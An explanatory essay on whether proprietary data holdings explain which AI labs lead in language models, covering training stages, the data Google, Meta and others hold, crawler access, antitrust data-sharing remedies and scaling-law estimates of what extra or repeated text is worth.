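# Does proprietary data explain which AI labs lead in language models?

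## How language models use data, and what a decisive advantage would require

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of existing writing and code, and often on pictures, sound and video as well. OpenAI or Anthropic has often had the leading model, although neither started with data comparable to that of Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. If having the most data were enough to produce the best model, Google would be the favourite, since it has crawled the web for its search engine since the 1990s and owns YouTube. Meta has the posts on Facebook and Instagram, and SpaceXAI has the posts on X.

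A firm's data holding is the text, video, logs or posts that it already has through its other business. Proprietary data is a narrower category, covering data that one firm can use for training and that rivals cannot readily obtain. Much of a holding may not be proprietary. For example, Google's search index consists largely of copies of public web pages, many of which other firms' crawlers can also visit.

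### How developers build a model

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on a vast number of adjustable values called parameters. At first the parameters are random, so the output is gibberish.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the developer runs a huge corpus through the network. Software first cuts the text into tokens, the units that a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. At every position the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the training procedure then nudges the parameters so that the token that really came next would get a higher one. The average error is the training loss. For a text of T tokens it is

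$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

or, in words, the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right token. A model that gave the right token a probability of one half every time would have a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it a tenth would have a loss of 2.3. Lower is better. Nobody has to label anything, because the text itself supplies the right answers, and this is why pretraining can use text on such a scale.

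Some of what goes into these corpora is public. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content on a standard template, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) lists Common Crawl (a free archive of web pages), pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected between about 2018 and December 2025, non-public material from partners, and synthetic data (training material written by a model). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, has much the same entries, plus commercially licensed datasets and physical texts that the company acquired. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes web documents, code, images,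 audio and video, and has a catch-all entry for datasets that Google acquires or generates in the course of its business.

The template has only three size bands. For text, OpenAI and Anthropic both ticked the top one, more than 10 trillion tokens, or about 7.5 trillion words. So did Google, according to a post on a Korean forum for machine-learning programmers, *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026). Google, which has a search index, is therefore in the same band as the two firms without one. This is limited evidence of parity, because the top band has no upper limit. A corpus of 11 trillion tokens and one of 200 trillion would get the same tick. Google and OpenAI both report more than a million hours each of audio and video, while Anthropic marks both as not applicable.

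Pretraining often has several stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a model that the Allen Institute for AI documented openly. Its developers followed the main run with a "midtraining" stage on more selective data, then an extension to train the model on long documents.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text rather than helping the user. Given a question, it may well produce five more, since many web pages are lists of questions. Post-training then shapes what the model can do for users. Anthropic reports that it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 "substantial post-training" to make it an effective assistant. The Olmo developers did post-training in three steps, which are typical of the field, and each step needs its own kind of data.

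Supervised finetuning trains a model on questions paired with good answers. In the standard form, which *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes, the loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the answer's tokens count toward it. In preference tuning, a person, or sometimes another model, picks the better of two answers, and training makes answers like the preferred one more likely.

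In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies problems and a way of scoring answers. The model writes its own answers, and training adjusts its parameters to make those that scored better than expected more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer has an "advantage" of 0.75 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 and becomes less likely. A simulated task with automatic scoring is called a training environment. The model generates most of the text it trains on, but good problems with reliable scorers are scarce. Web archives contain few ready-made ones, so people have to make them.

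Developers get post-training data from several places. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real knowledge work, and it may also use people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding tool. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google mentions instructions with matching responses, human preferences and records of tool use. Outsiders learn little beyond such categories. When asked how it acquires its data, Google answered that it uses "most of these industry methods". The Stanford researchers, who grade developers on openness, scored that answer zero.

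Post-training has probably become more important over time. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes developers combining pretraining with "increasingly elaborate" later stages. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years or so after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with more reinforcement learning and the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. These changes may not have caused the speedup, since spending on compute was also rising. If they did, a web crawl now supplies less of the additional data that matters most.

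### Compute, algorithms and data

Data is one of three inputs to a model. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is another, and it is counted in arithmetic operations. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a simple trillion-parameter model needs around 6 × 10²⁵ operations to go once through 10 trillion tokens. A firm with ten times as much text would need ten times the compute to run the same model through all of it, so a large holding is no use to a firm that cannot pay to process it. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

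Algorithms are the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the recipes for filtering and mixing the training text. A better algorithm reaches a lower loss with the same text and the same amount of computation.

Data, compute and methods overlap, because labs can use compute and methods to produce or improve data. OpenAI used its earlier model GPT-5.4, among other models, to write training material for GPT-5.5, and it describes using synthetic data to fill in domains, languages and formats where specialised data is scarce. Filtering methods also produce a better corpus. This overlap makes it harder to credit a lead to a single input, and it gives a firm that is short of data some room to compensate with compute and better methods.

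### Model quality and commercial reach

A firm can lead in model quality, meaning how well its best model does on hard tasks, or in commercial reach, meaning how many people and businesses use its products and how much money they bring in. The two don't always go together. According to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war*, Google has products that billions of people use and capital spending of more than $180 billion in a year, but it chose to open its latest Gemini series with a fast, cheap model instead of a giant one. Several Chinese models rank not far below the best American ones in user votes, but Epoch AI estimates that the six leading Chinese firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

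Whether proprietary data explains who leads is mainly a question about quality, but reach also matters because users produce data. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) formalizes this loop, the "data flywheel", in which heavier use of a firm's model in one period gives the firm a learning advantage in the next. The paper varies the strength of this effect to see what follows, but does not measure it. If the effect is weak, reach and quality would be nearly independent.

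Model quality is hard to measure, and different tests rank models differently. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, with equal weight for knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers. On Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous answers, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 seventh in the week of November 16 to 22, 2026, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Those votes measure which answers users prefer, which may not reflect what the models can do. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology.

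### What would make a holding decisive

A holding is decisive if it puts its owner ahead on quality and keeps it there. For that, four things have to be true at once:

- Rivals cannot get an equivalent.
- The owner may use the data for training.
- The data makes the model better.
- The gain is too large for rivals to cancel with more compute or better methods.

A proprietary archive, however big, gives its owner little edge if a rival's crawl, licences and purchases teach a model the same things. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) recounts an argument by the legal scholars Gal and Lynskey that barriers to data can shield incumbents from newcomers, and that synthetic data may lower those barriers by replacing some collected data or extending a dataset that is too small. Their argument concerns data markets in general. In language models, synthetic data might favour the firm that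 already has the best model, since a better model can presumably write better training material, and that firm need not be the one with the archive.

A lab may also hold data that it doesn't have permission to train on. Anthropic trains on chats only if the user has agreed or has sent in feedback. Google lets publishers exclude their crawled pages from Gemini's training through a control called Google-Extended, so it can use more of the web for search than for training.

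A dataset's size in tokens or hours doesn't measure how much it improves a model. A billion near-identical posts may teach a model less than a shelf of textbooks, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all report removing duplicates and filtering what they collect. Researchers can test the value of a data source directly with an ablation, in which they train two models that differ only in that source and compare the results.

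Even a real gain may not last long enough to matter. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points above GPT-6 Astra, a model less than three months older. A data holding worth two points on that index would be an advantage, but one ordinary release by a rival could erase it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model first with 59 points on October 28, and within three weeks Anthropic and OpenAI had both passed it.

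### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Arguments about data and AI tend to conflate three claims: that language models need data, that a firm needs a large data holding to reach the frontier, and that a large holding is enough to get it there. The first is true, because a model can't be trained without a corpus. One clear case of a frontier firm without a large holding would refute the second, and one data-rich firm that lags behind would refute the third. Hardly anyone would defend the third claim as stated, since a firm with an archive but no chips couldn't train a model. A more sensible version is that data holdings determine the ranking of firms with similar compute and talent.

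A data holding is helpful as long as the firm does better with it than it would without it. Both sorts of counterexample are consistent with the claim that a holding is helpful, but that claim is much harder to test, because nobody can observe Google without YouTube. The benefit could be anywhere from negligible to nearly decisive, so the argument has to be about its size.

The useful data may be a continuing flow from users rather than a fixed stock. *Echo* (2026), which proposes a method for training AI agents on the refinements that users make to their work, predicts that the advantage will go to the firm that learns most efficiently from real use, which is not necessarily the one with the largest static corpus. This is still a prediction, and it comes from developers with a stake in the method, but it suggests that a firm could start without an archive and still build up data that rivals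 lack.

### Who leads in December 2026

Anthropic leads the Artificial Analysis index at the start of December 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, compared with a median of 40 for comparable models (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62. Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026), although Artificial Analysis (2026) had ranked Google seventh among labs in early September. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in late October, when its developer, Moonshot, had not yet released its parameters. The best open-weight models at that point (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) scored 32, according to Artificial Analysis. The lead usually changes quickly. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's separate capabilities index for roughly a year after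 March 2023, but the next-longest lead that Epoch AI has recorded lasted little more than three months.

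## What the large holdings contain, and what rivals can get instead

Five of the firms that train large language models also run services that collect huge amounts of text and video. Most of the sizes below are the owners' figures, and they describe the collections before any filtering.

| Owner | Holding | Published size | Closest substitute for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Search index | Hundreds of billions of pages | Its own crawler, or Common Crawl |
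| Google | Search logs | About 5 trillion searches a year | Its own users' queries, and some Google data under US and EU orders |
| Google | YouTube | 500 hours of video uploaded a minute | Videos scraped against YouTube's terms |
| Google | Scanned books | More than 40 million | Books bought and scanned, or pirated copies |
| Meta | Public posts on Facebook and Instagram | Hundreds of billions of images, tens of billions of videos | Licensed or scraped posts from other sites |
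| SpaceXAI | Posts on X | About 500 million a day | Licensed or scraped posts from other sites |
| Microsoft | GitHub, LinkedIn and Bing | Hundreds of millions of code repositories, over a billion LinkedIn members | Public code, which anyone can copy |
| ByteDance | Video on TikTok and Douyin | More than a billion TikTok users a month | Other video sites |

The owners train their models on this material. *Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) reports that Meta has used public Facebook and Instagram posts, including a database of billions of posts and images in more than 100 languages, and that Microsoft has used content from LinkedIn, Bing and GitHub. X gave its users' posts to the developer of Grok and then restricted other AI firms' access to them.

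Holdings of posts are large but not enormous by pretraining standards. If posts average 20 tokens, which is probably an overestimate, 500 million posts a day would come to a little under 4 trillion tokens a year, and many of those would be spam, repetition or fragments of conversation.

### A year of YouTube in tokens

YouTube is the holding that people most often cite as Google's unique asset. Its usual upload figure, 500 hours of video a minute, allows an upper limit on how much text a year of it could supply. A year has 525,600 minutes, and a person speaking at 150 words a minute gets through 9,000 words an hour, so

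$$500 \times 525{,}600 \approx 263 \text{ million hours}$$

$$263 \text{ million} \times 9{,}000 \approx 2.4 \text{ trillion words} \approx 3.2 \text{ trillion tokens}$$

The true number must be much lower, since this estimate assumes somebody is talking in every minute of every video. Many uploads are music, game footage or copies of other uploads.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic report only that their text corpora exceed 10 trillion tokens, while Meta reports training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion in 2024 and Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion in 2025. A year of YouTube speech would make at most 3.2 trillion tokens, or 8% of Llama 4 Scout's corpus. Ten years of uploads at the same rate would make 32 trillion tokens if every minute were speech, and perhaps 10 trillion if a third were. That would be a useful supplement to web text but not a replacement for it. The pictures and sound may be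 more useful than the words, particularly for models that generate video.

OpenAI has used some of this speech too. The New York Times reported in 2024 that the company had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. By the same arithmetic, a million hours is 9 billion words, or 12 billion tokens, which is about 0.4% of one year's uploads and about 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token corpus. OpenAI may have wanted natural conversation, which is rarer on the web than articles, but the transcripts can't have added much text. Google has told other companies that training on YouTube videos breaks its terms of service, so a rival that wanted the whole archive would face legal as well as practical problems.

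### How much public text there is

Anyone can download Common Crawl, which has collected more than 300 billion web pages since 2008. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the archive held about 130 trillion tokens, and that the indexed web, which is roughly what a search engine covers, held about 510 trillion. By these estimates, Google's index would contain about four times as much text as Common Crawl. The estimate for the indexed web is very uncertain, ranging from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion tokens.

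Much of the web is duplicated or worthless, so the raw amount of text overstates what a developer can use. Epoch AI also estimated an effective stock of public text written by people, which discounts poor pages and allows for training on good ones more than once. It put this stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If training sets kept growing at their recent pace, it expected developers to use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. As a rough check, a training set that began at Llama 3.1's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 and became two and a half times larger every year would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2027, which is within that range.

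Nobody outside the labs can tell how close they are to using up the effective stock of data. A corpus of "more than 10 trillion tokens" could be 3% of that stock or nearly all of it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference in December 2024 that the field had reached "peak data". In a separate analysis that year, Epoch AI added images, video and audio, and estimated a stock equivalent to 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. That range is too wide to settle much, but it does move a hard limit on data several years further into the future.

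Private data would become more valuable if public text ran short. While public text is plentiful, a data-rich firm can train on much the same corpus as its rivals, and its own archive adds a little. Once every lab has trained on all the good public text, a firm with unused private data would have an advantage that rivals couldn't get by crawling the web. This is a good reason to expect data holdings to matter more in the future than they have so far, provided that the unused data is good enough to train on and rivals can't make, buy or commission something equally useful.

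### Books, licences and piracy

Google's scanned books are an example of a holding for which rivals can buy a substitute. Google has scanned more than 40 million books since 2004. At 75,000 words, or 100,000 tokens, per book, they contain around 4 trillion tokens, slightly more than the upper limit for a year of YouTube. Professionals edited most of this text.

Anthropic had no such library, so it built one. It first downloaded more than seven million pirated copies from online "shadow libraries", then bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. Authors sued, and in June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books and scanning the purchased copies were both fair use, meaning that US copyright law allowed them without permission, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. In September 2025 Anthropic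 agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files.

That was a very large copyright settlement, but a frontier lab could afford it. Anthropic now spends as much on computing and infrastructure in about two weeks. The ruling also left labs free, at least in that court, to buy books cheaply and scan them. Seven million copies at 100,000 tokens each would be 0.7 trillion tokens, far fewer than Google's scans contain. But Google's collection also includes many editions of the same works and many titles that would teach a model little.

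Court filings in another lawsuit by authors showed that Meta also downloaded pirated books, even though it owned one of the largest collections of posts in the world. Whatever books add to a model's test scores, Meta evidently didn't think its own data could replace them.

Licensing is the other legal route. Reddit, a discussion site with about 50 million users, made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI for a steady supply of new posts, according to Radsch. After the Google deal, Reddit blocked other search engines from indexing its site, but OpenAI also had access through its own deal. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025, alleging that the company had scraped its posts without a deal.

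Radsch reviewed the public information on data licensing deals and found exclusivity between a data owner and an AI developer to be "extraordinarily rare". She concludes that licensed data is unlikely to be decisive as long as exclusivity stays rare, a significant concession given her argument that data entrenches the big firms. She worries about conditions that can work like exclusivity, such as a cloud provider offering a publisher computing credits or making access to a dataset depend on using its cloud. Secret terms also stop publishers from comparing prices. All of this favours firms with a lot of money, but those now include OpenAI and Anthropic.

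### Who can still crawl the web

Web pages are available as public data only if websites let crawlers in. Cloudflare, which carries about a fifth of global web traffic, can see which crawlers reach which pages. Its counts are the best evidence that Google has an advantage even in supposedly public data.

In October and November 2025, Google's crawler, Googlebot, reached 11.6% of the unique pages in Cloudflare's sample, as Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report* relates. OpenAI's GPTBot reached 3.6%, Microsoft's Bingbot 2.6%, and the crawlers of Anthropic and Meta 2.4% each. Palmieri and Hufnagel, in *Google's AI advantage*, published a second count for Cloudflare in January 2026, also covering two months:

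| Crawler | Googlebot's multiple, Oct–Nov 2025 | Googlebot's multiple, January 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | 4.8 | 1.70 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | 3.2 | 1.76 |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | 4.8 | 2.99 |
| Bingbot (Microsoft) | 4.5 | 3.26 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | – | 23.73 |
| CCBot (Common Crawl) | – | 714.48 |

The gap between Google and the two labs that most often lead shrank by about half or more from one count to the next. Google's share fell to about 8%, while Anthropic's roughly doubled, to an implied 4.7%. Because the gap changed so much in a few months, it seems to depend partly on how heavily each firm is crawling at the time. PPC Land's *Cloudflare CEO* reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, nonetheless wrote on January 30 that Google sees 3.2 times as much of the web as OpenAI and that "most data wins in AI", but his multiple matches the older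 count.

Google has an advantage, however, because Googlebot collects pages for both search and AI, and a site that blocks it disappears from Google's results. Among sites using Cloudflare's blocking tool, nearly seven times as many blocked crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot between July 2025 and January 2026. The gap may have widened since then. *What changed in Cloudflare on September 15, 2026*, a page by the e-commerce vendor Blaze Commerce, describes a new Cloudflare setting that blocks GPTBot and ClaudeBot but still lets Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot crawl for search.

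The crawl gap is a poor measure of a training advantage. The counts cover two months, but OpenAI has been collecting pages since about 2018, so it may already have a page that GPTBot missed in November. Developers also discard most of what they crawl, so extra pages help only if they are good and new. Search engines have to revisit every product listing and news page to stay current, which isn't necessary for a pretraining corpus. Google also isn't allowed to train on everything Googlebot fetches, because sites can opt out through its Google-Extended control. Cloudflare claims that sites can't block Googlebot's AI training without risking their place in search, yet its own report describes this control. Its complaint is stronger for the AI summaries in Google's search results, which the control doesn't cover.

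Cloudflare also has a commercial interest here, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and wants regulators to make Google split Googlebot in two. That is a reason to be careful with the conclusion Prince drew from the counts, though not to doubt the counts themselves. If more sites restrict crawling, the firms hurt most will probably be small ones that rely on Common Crawl, whose crawler reached about one page for every 714 that Googlebot did. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford to crawl widely and pay for licences.

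### The dispute over data and market power

Competition lawyers have argued over the same question, and they disagree about what kind of evidence counts.

Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group funded largely by foundations. She argues that the advantage comes from combining kinds of data, so examining one dataset at a time is a mistake. She distinguishes data that a firm's products generate, data it licenses, data it scrapes and data its models write. A firm can hold an archive of any of these, control who else gets access to it, and collect more as people use its products. Google can do all three. Publishers are afraid to withhold pages from its search engine, its users' queries show which answers were useful, and its AI features in search produce more queries. A rival might match any one of these assets and still fall behind a firm that combines them.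 She expects synthetic data to reinforce the advantage, though the firm with the best model for writing it may not be the one with the archive.

This is a coherent account of how data could entrench a firm, and it explains something that comparisons of corpus size miss. But Radsch doesn't measure how any of it affects a model's quality. She also counts OpenAI among the dominant firms, although it began without a search engine, a social network or a video site. Its position suggests that a firm can acquire the layers after it has a good model, rather than starting with the archive.

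Abbott (2026), in *AI, Antitrust, and the Mirage of Data Dominance*, argues the opposite, that data is valuable but not essential. A dataset that improves consumer search may be useless for medical coding, and a developer who lacks one source can turn to open datasets, licences, synthetic data or distillation (training one model on another's outputs). He thinks competition depends on whether rivals can work around missing data, and that the record shows they can. His main evidence comes from Stanford University's 2025 AI Index. On some benchmarks, the gap between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones shrank from 8.04% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025. Abbott reasons that if the incumbents' data were decisive, the gap would have grown or at least held steady.

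The inference doesn't work, because whether a lab releases its models' weights doesn't show how much data it holds. Meta, which has one of the largest holdings, was releasing open-weight models throughout that period, while OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no comparable holdings, kept their best models closed. A narrowing gap between open and closed models could even be a result of Meta's data. The size of the gap also depends on the test and the date. In late October 2026 the best open-weight models scored little more than half as much as the best closed one on the Artificial Analysis index. Abbott also cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model of GPT-3.5's quality, but that is weak evidence about who can train the best model.

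Abbott's argument about substitutes is more convincing than his statistic. Anthropic, for example, bought books to fill a gap in its data. Abbott's article has no funding statement. The research behind it first appeared as a working paper from the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute that foundations linked to the businessman Charles Koch have long supported.

Radsch and Abbott could both be partly right. Radsch is mostly concerned with who controls markets, and Abbott with whether new firms can enter them, but the quality of the best model depends on narrower factors. For example, a search monopoly could help Google keep its customers without making Gemini any better at mathematics.

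### What courts and regulators make Google share

Google must now give rivals part of its search data under two sets of rules. In the United States, Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered the final judgment on December 5, 2025. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying Apple and others to make Google the default search engine.

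Mehta did order Google to share data with "qualified competitors", and firms that compete with it in AI can qualify, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*. The order has three main parts:

- **Index data.** Google must hand over, once, a list of the pages it has crawled, with the dates on which it added or updated them and their spam scores, as FindLaw explains.
- **User data.** Google must share records of how people use its results, such as which links they click and how long they hover over them. It has to do so only a limited number of times.
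- **Search results.** Google must license its results to competitors for up to five years. In the first year a competitor may use them for at most 40% of its queries.

The data Google must share would be of limited use for training a language model. The index data would show a competitor which pages exist and which Google considers spam, but the competitor would still have to fetch the pages, and the sites could refuse. The user data matters more for search. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* quotes the court calling it "the bread and butter of Google's scale advantage". It could help a chatbot find better pages when it looks something up, without necessarily improving the underlying model. Google keeps its ranking signals and trained models, and the order doesn't cover YouTube or the scanned books.

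Competitors were still waiting for the data on May 7, 2026, when Mehta denied Google's request to suspend part of the judgment during its appeal. He found that the sharing was months away and could not yet be doing any harm, as MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026) reports. Google may ask again. Both sides have appealed, and they jointly asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, thinks the data could help competitors build their own search engines over the judgment's six years if Google prices it fairly and keeps it up to date. A competitor of Google helped fund the research behind his article.

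The European Union has gone further on search logs. *Google Must Share Anonymized Search Data With Rivals* (Southern, 2026) explains that EU rules require Google to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and with chatbots that can search the web. Rivals will get daily records for five years at prices based on cost, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026), and the first deliveries could come in early 2027. Google has appealed, arguing that the rules would expose people's private searches. Privacy filters will first remove some of the data, including searches containing words that fewer than 50 people used, as *Searches with words used by under 50 people won't reach Google rivals* (Rijo, 2026) reports. Smaller firms probably lack rare searches most, since any popular chatbot already receives plenty of common questions.

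## How much a model gains from more text

Extra text lowers a model's loss, but each additional trillion tokens lowers it by less than the one before. Researchers measure this by training many small models on different amounts of text and fitting a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from model size and the amount of text. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much a firm gains from having twice as much text as a rival.

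### The Chinchilla formula

Researchers at DeepMind published the best-known scaling law in 2022, and it became known as the Chinchilla law after one of their models. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. For a model with N parameters that reads D tokens once, they estimated the loss as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.28}}, \qquad E = 1.69,\; A = 406.4,\; B = 410.7$$

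E is the loss that remains however large the model and the corpus are, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The term with N is the loss from the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss from limited text. Both terms shrink slowly because their exponents are small. Halving the term with D takes about 12 times as much text.

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more text. The DeepMind team concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Labs had been building models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat DeepMind's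 earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a similar amount of compute because it was trained on four times as much text.

### What twice the text is worth

Suppose two firms each train a model with a trillion parameters. One has 15 trillion tokens of text, about what Meta used for Llama 3.1, and the other has 30 trillion.

$$15 \text{ trillion:}\quad 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.084 = 1.808$$

$$30 \text{ trillion:}\quad 1.69 + 0.034 + 0.069 = 1.793$$

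The firm with twice the text gets a loss about 0.015 (0.8%) lower. This raises the typical probability that its model gives to the right next token from 16.4% to 16.6%.

That comparison slightly understates the data-rich firm's advantage, because no amount of training can remove the floor of 1.69. The loss above the floor falls by 13%, from 0.118 to 0.103, which is a respectable gain. Loss has no fixed relationship to performance on useful tasks, so a small difference in loss may matter more than it looks.

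But the firm with twice the text also needs twice the compute to get this gain, 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations instead of 9 × 10²⁵. With only as much compute as its rival, it could train a model half the size on all 30 trillion tokens. Its loss would then be 1.802, only 0.006 lower than the rival's.

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab without a search engine or a social network, made about this doubling between its V3 and V4 models. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, puts V3's training data at 14.8 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek reports more than 32 trillion for V4. The additions included more multilingual text and selected scientific papers, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

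### How far to trust the constants

The 2022 constants were wrong. In 2024, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, a study from Epoch AI, recovered 240 of DeepMind's training runs from the coloured dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again:

$$L = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

DeepMind's fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the original researchers confirmed. The paper had also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which was enough to distort predictions. The mistaken constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the new ones imply about 20, which matches the ratio the team had found by other methods and used for Chinchilla. In a second check, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) found that DeepMind had overstated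 the precision of one exponent more than fortyfold, but that the main conclusion, to scale parameters and text together, still holds.

The correction halves the value of extra text at today's scale:

| Increase in text | Fall in loss, 2022 constants | Fall in loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens | 0.028 | 0.016 |
| 15 to 30 trillion tokens | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 150 to 300 trillion tokens | 0.008 | 0.003 |

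With the 2024 constants, a rival limited to 15 trillion tokens could instead double its model's size. It would use the same compute as the data-rich firm and gain almost as much (0.0069 against 0.0071), but its model would cost more to run.

Neither set of constants deserves much confidence at 15 trillion tokens, because that is 30 times the largest corpus in DeepMind's experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for other versions of the formula that matched the runs at least as well as the standard fit. When they extrapolated these versions to 300 times the largest compute in each set, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

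The formula also wrongly treats the effects of model size and text as independent. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, found that increasing both together lowers loss by more than the separate terms predict. On the study's own runs, a version of the formula that links the two cut the average error for the largest models from 5.2% to 0.7%. An error of 5% is several times the gain in the worked example, so the example gives only a sense of scale. The link somewhat favours data-rich firms, since text helps more when a firm can also afford a very large model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that a shortage of text hurt the larger models it tested more than the smaller ones.

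### Reading the same text again

The formula assumes that the model trains on every token once. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that it therefore doesn't distinguish the amount of text a model trains on from the amount its developer has. A firm with 15 trillion tokens can train its model on them twice, using the same compute as a rival that trains once on 30 trillion. Each full pass through a corpus is called an epoch.

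Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by training about 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, on text that they repeated to different degrees. Their largest model read 44 billion tokens four times and ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model reading 178 billion different tokens once. They described the effect with an "effective" amount of data. If U is the amount of unique text and R the number of repetitions after the first reading, then

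$$D' = U + 15\,U\,(1 - e^{-R/15})$$

Repeating text once helps a model nearly as much as adding new text, but the benefit levels off with further repetition. Under this formula, endless repetition could never be worth more than 16 times the original corpus. Useful gains ended at around 16 epochs.

Later experiments in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) measured the value of a repeated token more directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs of the same model on fresh text. During a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of new ones after about four or five epochs when the model read up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten when it read 300.

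Even at the low figure of 0.87, the data-poor firm's 15 trillion tokens, read twice, are worth about 28 trillion new ones. With the 2022 constants, its loss would be 1.794, against 1.793 for its rival. Twice the text therefore gives almost no advantage over a firm with the same compute that repeats its own corpus. The main doubt is whether this holds for larger models, because Chai and Xiong measured these values on models with at most 361 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than frontier models.

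Repetition has limits, and they are tighter for some models and some kinds of text:

- **Large models on a fixed corpus.** On the same billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters did best after about 15 epochs and one with 2 billion after about 4. When Chai and Xiong increased the text in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 for web text.
- **Code.** Twelve epochs of web text still beat one, but twelve epochs of code were clearly worse than one. Code is more predictable than prose, and a model seems to exhaust it sooner.
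- **Order.** Repeating each chunk several times in a row did far more damage than going through the whole corpus and starting again.

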